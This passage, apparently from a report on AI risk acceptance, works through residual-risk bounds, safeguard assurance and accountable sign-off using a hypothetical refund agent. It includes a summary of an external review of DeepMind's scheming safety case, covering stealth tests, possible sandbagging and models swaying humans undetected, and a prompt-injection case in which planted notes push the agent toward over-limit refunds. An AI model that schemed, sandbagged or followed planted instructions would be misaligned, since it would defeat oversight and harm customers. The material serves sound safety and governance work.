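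These bounds are slightly higher than the earlier formula gives because they come from two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The one-sided bounds would be 11.3% for 25 clean trials and 4.9% for 60. The choice doesn't change either decision here, but an analyst should choose between one-sided and two-sided bounds before seeing the results.

The upper limits for the first two factors are 37.9% for how often a planted note leads to an over-limit call and 6.0% for how often such a call goes through. Multiplied together, they mean that an over-limit call goes through in at most about 2.3% of sessions with a planted note. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the combined bound has at least 95% confidence, provided that the forced calls resemble the ones the model makes. Srivastava doesn't put a monetary value on this risk. To estimate that value,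 the shop would have to know how often customers plant notes and how much they ask for.

Even after the retest, the example permits only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, because there is still no evidence from real use that the agent never completes an unauthorized refund. The result seems sensible, but nobody has validated the framework that produced it. Srivastava says that a record could satisfy all his rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. It is also unknown whether two trained reviewers would give the same evidence the same status. The bounds and the loss equation are standard mathematics and do not depend on whether the framework is valid.

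Misuse and intended behaviour need separate estimates because either can cause harm without a failure. For misuse, such as splitting one unjustified claim into ten small ones, the expected loss is the probability of an attempt, times the probability that it succeeds against the safeguards, times the average severity of a success. For intended behaviour, such as correctly applying an unfair rule about receipts, the expected loss is the probability that correct behaviour causes harm, times the severity of that harm. If the same loss might appear under two headings, the sum of the estimates is a safe upper limit.

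### When a safeguard counts

A safeguard should lower the estimate only as far as someone has measured its effect. Srivastava distinguishes four cumulative levels of assurance:

- **Present:** the safeguard exists, and the organisation has recorded it.
- **Designed:** reviewers have confirmed that it works outside the model's judgement, that the model has no way round it, and that it fails safely.
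- **Observed:** tests under realistic attack have met targets that the organisation set in advance.
- **Verified:** an independent party has checked the evidence from those tests.

The shop's untested fraud monitor is at the first level, so the estimate includes no risk reduction from it. A safeguard against severe or irreversible harm must reach the third level before the estimate can include its effect.

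The best way to measure a safeguard's effect is to test the system with and without it, keeping everything else unchanged. In another of Srivastava's hypothetical examples, failures led to harm in 12 of 40 trials without the safeguard and in 1 of 80 with it. The observed rates imply that the safeguard prevents 96% of the harm. A cautious calculation divides the highest plausible rate with the safeguard by the lowest plausible rate without it, which gives 0.41, or a reduction of only 59%. The residual risk estimate should use 59% until there are more trials.

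Testers need to evaluate a human approver the same way. They need to count both the improper requests the approver catches and the proper ones the approver rejects, since someone who rejects everything would catch every improper request. An approver who can't block or reverse a payment shouldn't lower the estimate of residual risk.

A measured effect may not carry over to new attacks. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, warn that filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones, and that two capabilities can combine to create a risk that neither has alone. For example, the refund agent's access to customer records may be safe while the agent can reply only to the logged-in customer, but not if it can also email any address. The paper gives no measurements for this argument, but it is a good reason to credit a filter only for the kinds of attack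 the team tried, and to retest when the agent gains a new capability.

### What an average hides

An expected loss of two pence per session could mean that the shop loses two pence every session, or that it loses £20,000 once in a million sessions, which it might not survive. Averaging is even less suitable for irreversible harms. If the agent shows one customer's account to another, savings on later sessions can't make the information private again.

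Srivastava therefore estimates a *stressed loss* alongside the average. This is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, such as the server's limit check failing for a whole weekend while hundreds of customers exploit it. The scenario doesn't need a probability, because it is used to test whether the shop could withstand the loss. He also refuses to put a price on harms such as loss of privacy and add them to financial losses. An organisation that does this can make a disclosure look acceptable by pointing to faster service.

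Simple scoring can cause a similar problem. Khoo and colleagues rate impact and likelihood from one to five and require specific mitigation only for risks that reach a minimum on both. Their worked example, an agent that researches topics online, has minimums of three for impact and four for likelihood, and only 10 of its 38 possible risks meet both. These minimums would screen out a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of three. An organisation using such a scale should keep severe and irreversible harms on its list whatever their likelihood.

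Multiplying probability by severity stops being useful when the possible harm is extreme. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a system had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. The expected loss would then be infinite however good the safeguards were. They turn to a principle from British safety regulation, under which the risk owner reduces a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. This helps the owner decide when to stop, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the risk, and without one the owner can't easily show that further reduction would cost too much.

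### The DeepMind safety case

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026), published the following April, reports an outside assessment of that argument. Six reviewers each worked on the assessment for about a day a week over three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft of the paper, but otherwise had little contact with them.

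The safety case has two steps. First, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances that it can act on. Second, tests show that Gemini lacks at least one of these. An advantage of this kind of argument is that the developer doesn't have to prove that the model's goals are good.

The reviewers first read the case and wrote down their doubts separately, so that they would not influence one another. Two of them then each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and criticised each other's work. The team also modelled the system, worked out for itself how severe harm could occur, assessed the test evidence, and wrote three counter-cases against the most important parts of the argument. The final list had 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already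 identified.

Several defeaters concern the first step. The reviewers cite two accidents in which ordinary oversight failed and stealth played no part. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own threshold of $1 billion or about 100 deaths. Knight Capital's loss falls below it, but the estimated CrowdStrike loss is above it, which shows that people working under normal controls can cause severe harm without hiding anything.

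A model may also need less skill than DeepMind assumed, because a prompt can tell it where it is running and a badly configured account can give it access that it would otherwise have to obtain by stealth. DeepMind's case relied on human oversight but did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or who could shut it down. In one of the company's tests, models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

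The test evidence for the second step was weaker than it appeared. DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave the claim meaningful support. DeepMind acknowledged that the model might have been sandbagging but offered no argument for ruling it out. Most tests also examined the model without the tools, memory and monitors it would have in deployment.

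The reviewers judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. They considered expressing these judgements as probabilities but decided that the numbers would be too subjective and the tests were too closely related.

DeepMind called the defeaters it listed important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that the company considered the remaining risk acceptable. They objected that it had neither estimated the risk from each defeater nor explained why that risk was tolerable. In their view, a defeater can remain in a finished case only if someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk it leaves. Because DeepMind had not made that assessment, there was no defined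 residual risk for anyone to accept.

This judgement concerns the quality of an argument and does not show that Gemini was dangerous. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be harsh for a research paper. But their objection would apply to any organisation that lists its doubts in a report and then approves the system without assessing those doubts.

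The reviewers also argue that behavioural tests alone could never have been enough. Industries that deal with severe harm often require failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about three billion independent, realistic trials without a failure to demonstrate that. It therefore has to supplement its tests with evidence about the design, the development process and the organisation.

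Feakins and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion a month earlier, when they called for safety cases for advanced AI to use evidence from throughout development. They also object when a developer attaches test results to a claim without arguing that the results support it, a gap the reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case too. Because two groups found this gap in different material, it is more likely to be a weakness of current practice than a lapse by one company.

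The reviewers want a developer to show quantitatively that the remaining risk from each hazard is below a target, whereas Feakins and colleagues accept qualitative arguments and expect many quantitative methods to struggle with systems this uncertain. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But that figure measures residual risk only if the model behaves in use as it did in those tests, which more tests of the same kind cannot establish. The reviewers' demand is reasonable for a payment server, where testers can force thousands of calls, but for a model's hidden abilities it would probably be more honest to explain why nobody can yet give an exact figure than to give one.

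### Recording what nobody knows

Such a statement has to be hard to misread. A later reader or a spreadsheet may treat a blank cell as zero. Khoo and colleagues' five-point scale has no entry for an unknown likelihood, so a team with no evidence has to guess, and a low guess can remove the risk from the list. Srivastava requires an upper bound or an explicit "no estimate" for each risk, and one of four statuses for every claim: supported within stated limits, refuted, unresolved, or not applicable for a documented reason.

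For his refund agent, the record might look like this.

| Possible harm | Estimate | Limits of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An over-limit refund goes through | At most 6.0% of forced calls, from 0 of 60 | Covers only this configuration and these kinds of call; frequency of attacks unknown |
| One customer sees another's data | At most 6.0% of forced attempts, from 0 of 60 | Harm is irreversible, so a low average is not enough |
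| An unauthorized refund goes through in real use | No estimate | No data from live use |
| The refund policy treats customers unfairly | No estimate | Nobody has collected data on outcomes |

The last two rows matter most to the accepting authority because a summary of the test results would have left them out. A lack of complaints would not fill them in either, unless someone had been looking for the harm with a method that could have found it.

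The record should also include the assumptions behind the estimates. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask analysts to list each simplification and argue that it is "true enough" for the decision, and ask decision-makers to write down what they do not understand and whether it matters. They applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but have not yet tested it with real decision-makers. They found that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but developers do not currently supply safety cases to customers.

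The shop is in the same position. It should record as unresolved how the vendor's model might behave in untested situations, and rely on the server check, which limits the loss whether or not the model can be trusted. For harms that no such check can prevent, such as a misleading answer about a customer's rights, the estimate of residual risk should still include this uncertainty.

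## Who should accept the residual risk

Before the shop goes ahead with the refund agent, someone has to decide whether quicker refunds are worth some chance of improper payments and of one customer seeing another's data, which more calculation cannot settle. Neither the red team, which knows the most about the agent's weaknesses, nor the product manager, who knows the most about its benefits, should be the one to accept the risk.

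### Four separate jobs

"Signing off" on a risk can mean any of four things. A colleague may have *estimated* the risk, like the analyst who found that at most 6.0% of forced over-limit calls would go through. They may have *recommended* a decision, such as a 30-day pilot. They may *own* the system, keeping it running and arranging its repairs. Or they may have *accepted* the risk by deciding that the shop will go ahead despite it.

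Other analysts can check a risk estimate against the test record and correct it. But a recommendation can be poor even when the estimate behind it is right, because the adviser may care more about speed, or less about privacy, than the shop's customers do. A red team can offer advice but should keep it separate from its findings, so that the accepting authority can reject the advice without doubting the evidence.

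*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an agent. It requires evidence that the technology can support the use, permission under law, contract and company policy, and an accountable decision to accept the residual risk. Each requirement must be met separately, so good test results do not amount to acceptance of the risk, and an executive's signature cannot make an unlawful deployment lawful. The paper illustrates the method only with a fictional bank, but these requirements are separate whether or not the rest of the method works.

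### The argument

The usual case for keeping the decision away from the testers and the agent has three premises:

1. Accepting a risk is a judgment about whose harm is tolerable for what benefit.
2. That judgment belongs to someone who is able to refuse.
3. Whoever makes it must answer for the outcome.

The conclusion is that neither the red team nor the agent should accept the risk.

One objection to the first premise is that a company could set a limit in advance and compare the estimated risk with it, but choosing the limit also takes judgment. Barrett and colleagues give limits of this kind to RobotCorp, their fictional robotics company, whose robots share a workspace with people. The risk of physical harm to its own employees and its customers' employees must be very low, and losses from faulty code must stay below $10 million. Before analysts could check whether an agent met these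 limits, somebody would have to choose the $10 million figure and decide what "very low" means. A limit also can't be applied where the analysts have recorded "no estimate", as they did for two of the four harms in the refund agent's record.

Value judgments also affect the risk estimate. An analyst who reports a 95% upper bound has treated a 5% chance of error as tolerable, which may be too high when the harm is irreversible. Before testing begins, the accepting authority should therefore help choose the confidence level and the harms to look for.

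The second premise depends on what happens before anyone decides. According to a US Air Force briefing (2015), if engineers find a new high risk in an aircraft fleet already in service, the fleet stays on the ground until a senior official accepts the risk. In many companies, an agent would keep running while managers discussed the problem, so delay would have the same effect as acceptance. An authority can truly refuse only if the agent stays off without their approval. Even then, grounding a fleet is so disruptive that the official may feel pressure to sign at once, and the Air Force wrote a new policy to manage these cases.

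Someone who faces no consequences for refusing to accept a risk may refuse too often. If the shop never deploys the agent, customers might wait a week for refunds they could have had in a minute. The person who decides should therefore also answer for the benefits lost by refusing. This is a reason not to leave the decision to a safety officer whose employer judges them only by the number of incidents.

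The third premise has a practical justification, since people who expect to explain a loss have a reason to read the evidence. But naming one person can create a scapegoat, as when a junior manager signs for a launch that the chief executive has already announced. The second premise guards against this, because a manager who couldn't have stopped the launch was not the accepting authority. A manager can be fired over a £2 million loss but probably can't repay it, so the company must also remain liable. Because managers change jobs, the duty should belong to the post, with each new holder reviewing the acceptances they inherit.

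The agent should not accept the residual risk. It can decline a request, but it has no money or position to lose, and the shop may have replaced its model by the time anyone asks for an explanation. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) applies the same principle to software development, where carrying out a change does not give an agent the authority to accept its risk. The payment server may still approve small refunds automatically, because a person has accepted the risk of the rule it applies.

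The three premises allow the red team to accept the residual risk, since a contract could give it a veto and make it liable for losses. But accepting a risk would compromise the red team's independence, because it would then have an interest in that decision looking right and might go easier on the system at the retest. So the argument needs a fourth premise, that the person who weighs the evidence should not also have produced it. The red team can still have the power to demand a halt. Wrongly pausing the refund agent for a day costs the shop little, so several people can safely have that power even if only one can approve a restart.

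### Comparing the candidates

The table shows how the usual candidates compare. Job titles vary, so it describes the typical position.

| Candidate | Can they refuse? | What do they answer for? | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product owner | Yes, but only by delaying their own project | Delivery and running costs | Own the system and accept minor risks |
| Security chief | Often only by objecting | Incidents, but rarely lost sales | Advise, and order an emergency halt |
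| Senior executive | Yes | Profits and losses of the business unit | Accept serious risks |
| Board | Yes | The survival and conduct of the company | Set limits and accept risks that could ruin the company |
| Customer | Only by not using the service | Nothing, though they may suffer the harm | Agree to some risks to themselves, if they understand them |
| Regulator | Only where the law allows | The public interest | Decide which risks no company may accept |

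The executive in charge of customer operations is probably the best person to accept the refund agent's residual risk. That executive is responsible for refunds whether a clerk or an agent pays them, and benefits from good service as well as losing from bad payments. Because the agent could cause irreversible harm by disclosing a customer's data, Srivastava's rule that the approver should be neither the evaluator nor the business owner applies, which excludes the product manager.

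A board has more authority than any executive, but it meets infrequently and usually works from summaries, so it is better suited to setting the level of loss above which it must make the decision. Customers are poor candidates for accepting the risk because most have no practical way to assess the agent. A customer who accepts shop terms that mention an AI assistant has not made an informed decision about the 6.0% bound.

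Some decisions need more than one accepting authority. Wang and Liu give the example of an order system that starts to distinguish orders a customer cancelled from orders that expired because payment came too late. AI agents can write the code quickly, but someone must decide what happens when a payment arrives just after an order expires. In what Wang and Liu call a *multi-anchor* organisation, the people responsible for orders and those responsible for payments must both accept the change, whereas in a *single-center* organisation one person has the final say.

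The number of signatures doesn't show how many people have independent authority. If five managers approve a change but their director can overrule them all, only the director has it. A privacy officer also has it if nobody can normally override their refusal. Wang and Liu have not tested their theory on real organisations, but the distinction is useful when reading an approval form. The shop could require both the operations executive and the privacy officer to accept the refund agent. It should then specify which risks each one accepts, because otherwise each may assume that the other has reviewed the difficult ones.

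### The military model

The US military matches the rank of the accepting authority to the level of risk. Its system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012, and the most recent version, with its first set of changes, is the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The standard leaves the choice of accepting authorities to Department of Defense instructions, and the department's engineering instruction (DoD, 2020) sets them as follows.

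| Level of risk | Who accepts it | Must the user's representative concur first? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, who heads buying for a service such as the Navy, or the equivalent for the whole department | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium | The programme manager | No |
| Low | The programme manager | No |

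Accepting a high risk can require a very senior official. Under the US Navy's *OPNAVINST 5100.24B* (2007), that official was an assistant secretary of the Navy.

The process divides the work much as the shop should. The lead systems engineer, who works for the programme manager, tries to eliminate each hazard and assesses the risk of those that remain. A representative of the system's users takes part throughout. Before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, the engineer must document that the right authority has accepted its risk. When several services share a programme, the accepting authorities come from the lead service, so that service cannot leave the decision to a partner.

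User concurrence brings in people who know the working conditions and may get hurt. At the shop, the head of the staff who approve large refunds could give this concurrence, since that person would know whether approvers can cope with 300 requests a day. Concurrence differs from acceptance because the authority can still refuse a risk that the users would tolerate.

The same hazard can need more than one acceptance. According to a 2012 briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, an acceptance applies to one configuration and one set of operating conditions. If a later event carries a greater risk, the programme needs a new acceptance. The shop might let its operations executive approve a pilot on 5% of requests but require the board's approval before the agent handles every refund.

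The graded system is weak at the boundaries between levels. A programme manager can accept medium risks but must send serious ones to a superior, and the engineer who assesses the level works for that manager. Both may be honest, but the manager has a reason to prefer the lower rating. The organisation can avoid this conflict of interest by having someone outside the product team assign the level.

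Another weakness is that risks can add up. A product manager could accept twenty medium risks one at a time without anyone asking whether they were serious in combination. The instruction requires programme reviews to address every serious and high risk, but its system-safety rules do not require anyone to combine the medium ones. A company that copies the table should make somebody responsible for assessing the combined risk.

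Military units do not all apply the levels the same way. Under a US Air Force supplement, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), one test complex treats serious software risks as high. The standard may also change, because a working group had identified 62 gaps in it and was considering a revision, according to a briefing published by NDIA (2024).

The Air Force renamed its programme executive officers "portfolio acquisition executives" on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). Its process guide treats the two titles as synonymous until the policies are updated, so the renamed officials presumably now accept serious risks. Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth as saying that each would be a "single accountable official".

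That fits the third premise well, but the reform is also meant to deliver equipment faster, according to AFLCMC's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*. An official accountable for speed has more reason to accept a risk than to spend months reducing it, so the user's concurrence matters more under the new arrangement.

### The authorizing official

Civilian agencies of the US government use a different approach. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (second revision, 2018), a senior *authorizing official* decides whether to accept the residual risk. The framework covers federal information systems other than those for national security, and companies can use it voluntarily.

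NIST's guidance on this role, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, describes authorization as a management decision that explicitly accepts risk, including the risk of harm to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. The official is responsible and accountable for that risk and must be a federal employee. A contractor can therefore build, test and run an agency's system but cannot accept its risk. The same rule would prevent the shop from delegating its decision to a consultancy.

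Authorizing officials either oversee a system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. Both roles help make it realistic for an official to refuse a risk. An official with a budget can pay for a repair instead of accepting the risk, and one responsible for the work will notice what the agency loses if the system stays off.

NIST's framework also lists risk analysis, the response to the risk, the authorization decision and the report on it as separate tasks, some of which the earlier revision had combined. The same official may take part in several of them, but separating them makes it harder to skip a step, because a decision to go ahead can no longer substitute for an analysis or for a choice about how to reduce the risk.

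Officials also authorize *common controls*, safeguards that several systems share. The shop's payment check is one, since it applies to refunds by clerks as well as by the agent. Whoever runs the payment server should answer for keeping the check in place, because the person who accepts the refund agent's risk depends on the check but doesn't control it.

The military model assigns the worst risks to more senior people but may divide one system's risks among several people. NIST's model gives one official a view of the whole system, but that official may be too senior for small decisions or too junior for grave ones. The shop can combine the two models by appointing one accepting authority for the agent and basing that person's seniority on the agent's worst risk.

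Federal agencies have further rules for AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum safeguards for *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for a particular use after assessing the risk in context and finding that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to justify the waiver in writing. An agency should check for later amendments before relying on these terms.

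A waiver removes a safeguard, so it can increase the residual risk that someone else has already accepted. The memorandum also asked chief AI officers to promote the use of AI, which gives them a reason to grant waivers. An agency can limit both problems by requiring the authorizing official to reconsider the system whenever the chief AI officer grants a waiver.

### Duties with no public owner

Advanced AI developers publish safety frameworks that name some of their decision-makers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) identifies a Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and a Long-Term Benefit Trust in Anthropic's documents. OpenAI's documents name a Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of the board. Outsiders also need to know which decisions each role can make.

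For the paper, researchers from Oxford and the research organisation SaferAI worked with two independent authors to look for this information in June 2026. They combined published frameworks, risk reports and laws into a description of one generic developer that uses AI coding agents internally. They then listed each action that keeps the agents under control, who takes it and what information that person receives. Where the documents named nobody, they recorded a gap rather than guessing. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

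Several important duties had no named owner:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents

California's SB 53 requires risk assessments and quarterly summaries. Developers must also report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. A company can comply without publishing who carries out these duties, but outsiders then can't know whom to ask when a report is late or wrong.

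The documents were similarly vague about who writes the rules that the safeguards apply. They described sandboxes, access controls and lists of permitted commands, but not who decides what goes on the lists. The shop would have the same problem if everyone knew that the payment server enforced the refund limit but no one was responsible for setting it.

The most worrying gap is that the documents gave a senior safety officer the authority to approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but named nobody with the authority to cut that use back. If this reflects practice, the company has no clear way to withdraw its acceptance of a risk. Carlucci and colleagues also describe how an organisation can take so long to decide to stop an agent that the order, though correct, comes too late. Naming one person with the power to stop the agent, and a deputy for nights and holidays, would remove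 much of that delay.

The analysis covers only public documents, and the companies may have assigned all these duties internally. The generic developer is a composite, so a particular company may not have every gap. Other analysts might draw the boundaries differently. Language models helped read the sources, and people checked the results. The findings are therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot verify who is responsible, but weak evidence that no one is responsible.

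### Harm to people who never agreed

Suppose a customer sends a gift to her brother. He has never used the shop, gains nothing from faster refunds, and has a private reason to keep his address secret. If the refund agent might show his address to a stranger, it is not obvious who could accept that risk for him.

User concurrence would not protect him, because the user's representative speaks for the people who will operate the system. The military seems to see a need to consider outsiders too. The agenda for *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E*, a briefing by Hales (2023), links the defence department's work on reducing civilian harm with the 2023 changes to the standard. NIST's authorizing official explicitly accepts risk to individuals and other organisations. A public official can claim some legal authority to accept that risk on the public's behalf,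 but a shop's executive cannot.

A strict rule against imposing risk on people without their consent would also prohibit delivery vans, since every pedestrian would have to agree to them. The opposite rule, which accepts any deployment whose total benefits exceed its total harms, would let the shop trade away the brother's safety to save thousands of customers a few minutes each.

It is better to limit which risks the executive may accept. Cuneo and colleagues do not allow revenue or savings to override legal duties, and they want the assessment to cover people outside the organisation. Barrett and colleagues have RobotCorp protect its customers' employees as well as its own. The executive could also compare the agent with a human clerk who has the same access. If the agent would leave outsiders worse off than the clerk does, the shop should not deploy it in that form, even if customers like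 it.

The executive's acceptance also does not bind the brother, who keeps any right to complain or claim compensation. Because he can't refuse the risk, the shop should be willing to spend more on reducing it than it would for a customer who understood and chose it. Here the shop can easily reduce the risk by removing the agent's access to gift recipients' addresses, which the agent doesn't need to issue refunds.

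### A model the deployer cannot inspect

The shop can't examine its vendor's model, and the vendor doesn't know what the shop lets the model do, so the two accept different risks. The vendor decides whether the model is safe enough to offer for a range of uses, and should answer for the accuracy of what it tells its customers. The shop decides whether to use the model for refunds, and answers for the permissions, limits and staff around it. Only the shop can refuse that use, so the vendor's decision to release the model cannot replace the shop's acceptance. If the vendor hid a known fault, it should share liability for the result, but the shop's executive would still have to explain why one hidden fault was enough to cause a loss.

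The shop's executive can accept the remaining uncertainty about the model if the server caps the agent's refunds at, say, £500 per day, because the maximum loss from refunds is then known whatever the model does.

This reasoning does not apply to RobotCorp. A fault in its software could injure someone who works beside a robot, and no spending limit would prevent that. The company could let the coding agent write reports and test tools, but keep it away from the code that controls movement unless independent safety mechanisms would stop the robot in time. If the vendor's evidence isn't good enough and RobotCorp can't build those mechanisms, the chief executive should refuse to let the agent work on movement code.

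The shop also needs to know when the vendor changes the model. ATO Pathways' *CA-6* describes how, for cloud services that federal agencies use, the provider lists the types of change that could affect risk and the authorizing side approves them. A shop could ask for the same in its contract, but a small one may lack the bargaining power to get it. It would then have to treat every unexplained change in the agent's behaviour as a possible model change.

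Under Cuneo and colleagues' method, an earlier demonstration that a component is adequate counts only while the conditions of that demonstration, including version and workload, still hold. A vendor's evidence that its model resists instructions planted in office email would therefore not cover instructions planted in the notes in the shop's order records.

### An executive paid to launch

An executive with the authority to refuse a risk may still have a strong personal reason to accept it. Suppose the operations executive earns a £40,000 bonus if the refund agent goes live by December. The agent has a 5% chance of causing a £2 million loss, which a two-month retest would prevent. The shop should wait, because the expected loss from launching now is £100,000, while the delay would cost it £60,000 in savings.

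For the executive herself, the loss would mean dismissal, at a personal cost of perhaps £200,000. A 5% chance of that is an expected cost of £10,000, much less than the bonus, so being accountable for the outcome does not remove her incentive to launch. The timing strengthens that incentive, because she receives the bonus in December and the loss may come a year later.

Excluding everyone who benefits from the company's success would be impractical, because most senior staff have salaries, shares or careers that depend on it. An authority with no interest in the benefits may also refuse too readily. A payment tied to a launch date is a more serious conflict because it rewards the executive for accepting the risk. Shares that she must keep for several years are less of a problem, since a large loss would also reduce their value.

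The simplest remedy is to stop tying the executive's bonus to the launch date and instead pay it for a year of good service with few improper refunds. She might then have a reason to overlook incidents, so someone else should count them. If the company won't change the bonus, it should give the decision to another executive. Asking her to disclose the conflict isn't enough, because she would still have both the bonus and the decision.

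In a very small company, there may be no one other than the founder to accept the residual risk. A founder who owns the company bears more of the loss than a salaried executive would, but may still gamble if the business will fail without a launch. The founder could ask an outside director, or an insurer that would pay part of the loss, to agree before the agent goes live. They would know the business less well than the founder, but would have less to lose by refusing.

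## What a formal risk acceptance contains

The operations executive has the authority to accept the refund agent's risk by telling the product manager to go ahead. But if she did only that, nobody could establish six months later which version of the agent she had agreed to, whether she knew about the growing approval queue, or whether she would still have agreed after the vendor changed the model.

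A risk acceptance is *formal* when it adds six things to a manager's consent: criteria set before the results arrive, a named decision-maker, the evidence behind the decision, the conditions attached to it, an end date, and a record that other people can check. Most of these only require writing down what the manager already knows. Setting the criteria in advance is harder because it can force her to reject a risk she would like to accept.

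### A model acceptance

The shop's repaired agent sends rejected refund requests to human approvers, and their queue could grow from 40 items a day to 300. Suppose the testers mixed 30 improper requests into the queue while it ran at 40 a day, and the approvers rejected them all. Nobody has yet tested the approvers at 300 a day, so that finding is unresolved, but the executive wants to start a pilot. Her formal risk acceptance could fit on a page or two.

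| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criteria, fixed on 1 March 2027 | Upper bounds of 10% on over-limit refunds and on disclosures in forced tests, and 15% on improper requests that approvers pass; refund losses of at most £20,000 |
| Configuration | The model, prompt, refund tool, payment check and data access listed in the test record; no credit tool; no access to gift recipients' addresses |
| Permitted use | Refund requests from logged-in customers, up to 5% of all requests |
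| Findings and status | Planted notes make the model request over-limit refunds: confirmed, and the payment server blocks them. Goodwill credits bypassed the limit: repaired and retested. Approvers may miss improper requests in a long queue: unresolved |
| Residual risk | Over-limit refund: at most 6.0% of forced calls. Disclosure of another customer's data: at most 6.0% of forced attempts. Approver passes an improper request: at most 11.6% at 40 a day, no estimate above that. Unfair refund policy: no estimate |
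| Compensating safeguards | The server admits at most 40 requests a day to the queue, pays at most £500 a day on the agent's requests, and returns only the logged-in customer's records; testers tried to break all three limits and failed |
| Dissent | The head of security would wait for a test at 300 a day. The executive replies that the queue cannot pass 40 during the pilot |
| Conditions | Weekly stop drill; daily count of attempted and completed refunds; approver test at 300 a day by 20 April, arranged by the head of refunds |
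| Expiry | 30 April 2027, after 30 days |
| Triggers for withdrawal | One over-limit refund without valid approval, one disclosure, a failed drill, or any change to the model, tools or payment check; the duty manager then disables the agent's credentials |
| Decision and signatures | Approved with limits by the operations executive, for refund losses, and the privacy officer, for disclosures |

### Filling in the fields

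The executive chose the 15% limit for approvers before the test. If the testers had stopped after 20 clean trials, the upper bound would have been 16.8%, and she would have had to order more trials or change her limit. She may have good reasons to change it, but the acceptance should then show both limits and explain the change. Otherwise a later reader will assume that she chose the final limit independently of the result.

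The configuration has to be specific enough for an engineer to check whether the running system matches it. Vendors often let customers request the "latest" version of a model, which can change overnight, so an acceptance that names the model this way does not cover a fixed system.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) offers a useful checklist for permitted use. It divides an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Inferences are easy to forget. For example, the refund agent might conclude from a customer's earlier claims that she is dishonest, then treat her next claim more strictly. If the shop doesn't want this, the acceptance should forbid it and the testers should check for it.

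Accepting a risk does not change the status of a finding, so Srivastava records the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the deployment decision separately. Many organisations use issue-tracking software that closes a ticket once a manager marks it "risk accepted". The approver finding would then disappear from the list of open problems, even though nobody had tested the approvers at 300 a day. The ticket should stay open, with a link to the acceptance and its expiry date.

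The compensating safeguards must stop the particular harm that the unresolved finding could cause. Handling only 5% of requests limits how often improper refunds happen, but an approver with 300 items to read could still pass one. When an unresolved claim concerns severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava's rules also require the organisation to name a tested safeguard, outside the model, that keeps the harm from reaching anyone. The shop could partly recover the money, so this rule does not strictly apply to its finding, but the cap of 40 meets it anyway.

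The document should record dissent because the executive may be wrong, and a later investigator will want to know whether anyone warned her. Recording the dissent also makes her answer it. The head of security's written objection led to a date for the missing test, which a spoken one might not have. The field should name the dissenter only if that person agrees, since some people will object more freely if they aren't named.

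Unlike a safeguard, a condition requires someone to act, so each condition needs an owner and, where possible, a deadline. The red team's leader should sign a short statement that the acceptance describes the team's findings correctly. This stops a project manager from quietly changing "unresolved" to "minor", but it doesn't make the team responsible for the decision.

### The possible decisions

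Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, the authorizing official uses an *authorization package* to decide whether a system may operate. The package contains an executive summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports, and a *plan of action and milestones*, which lists the remaining weaknesses and when the agency intends to fix them. The official can authorize the system, usually with terms and conditions and an end date, or deny authorization, which halts the system if it is already running.

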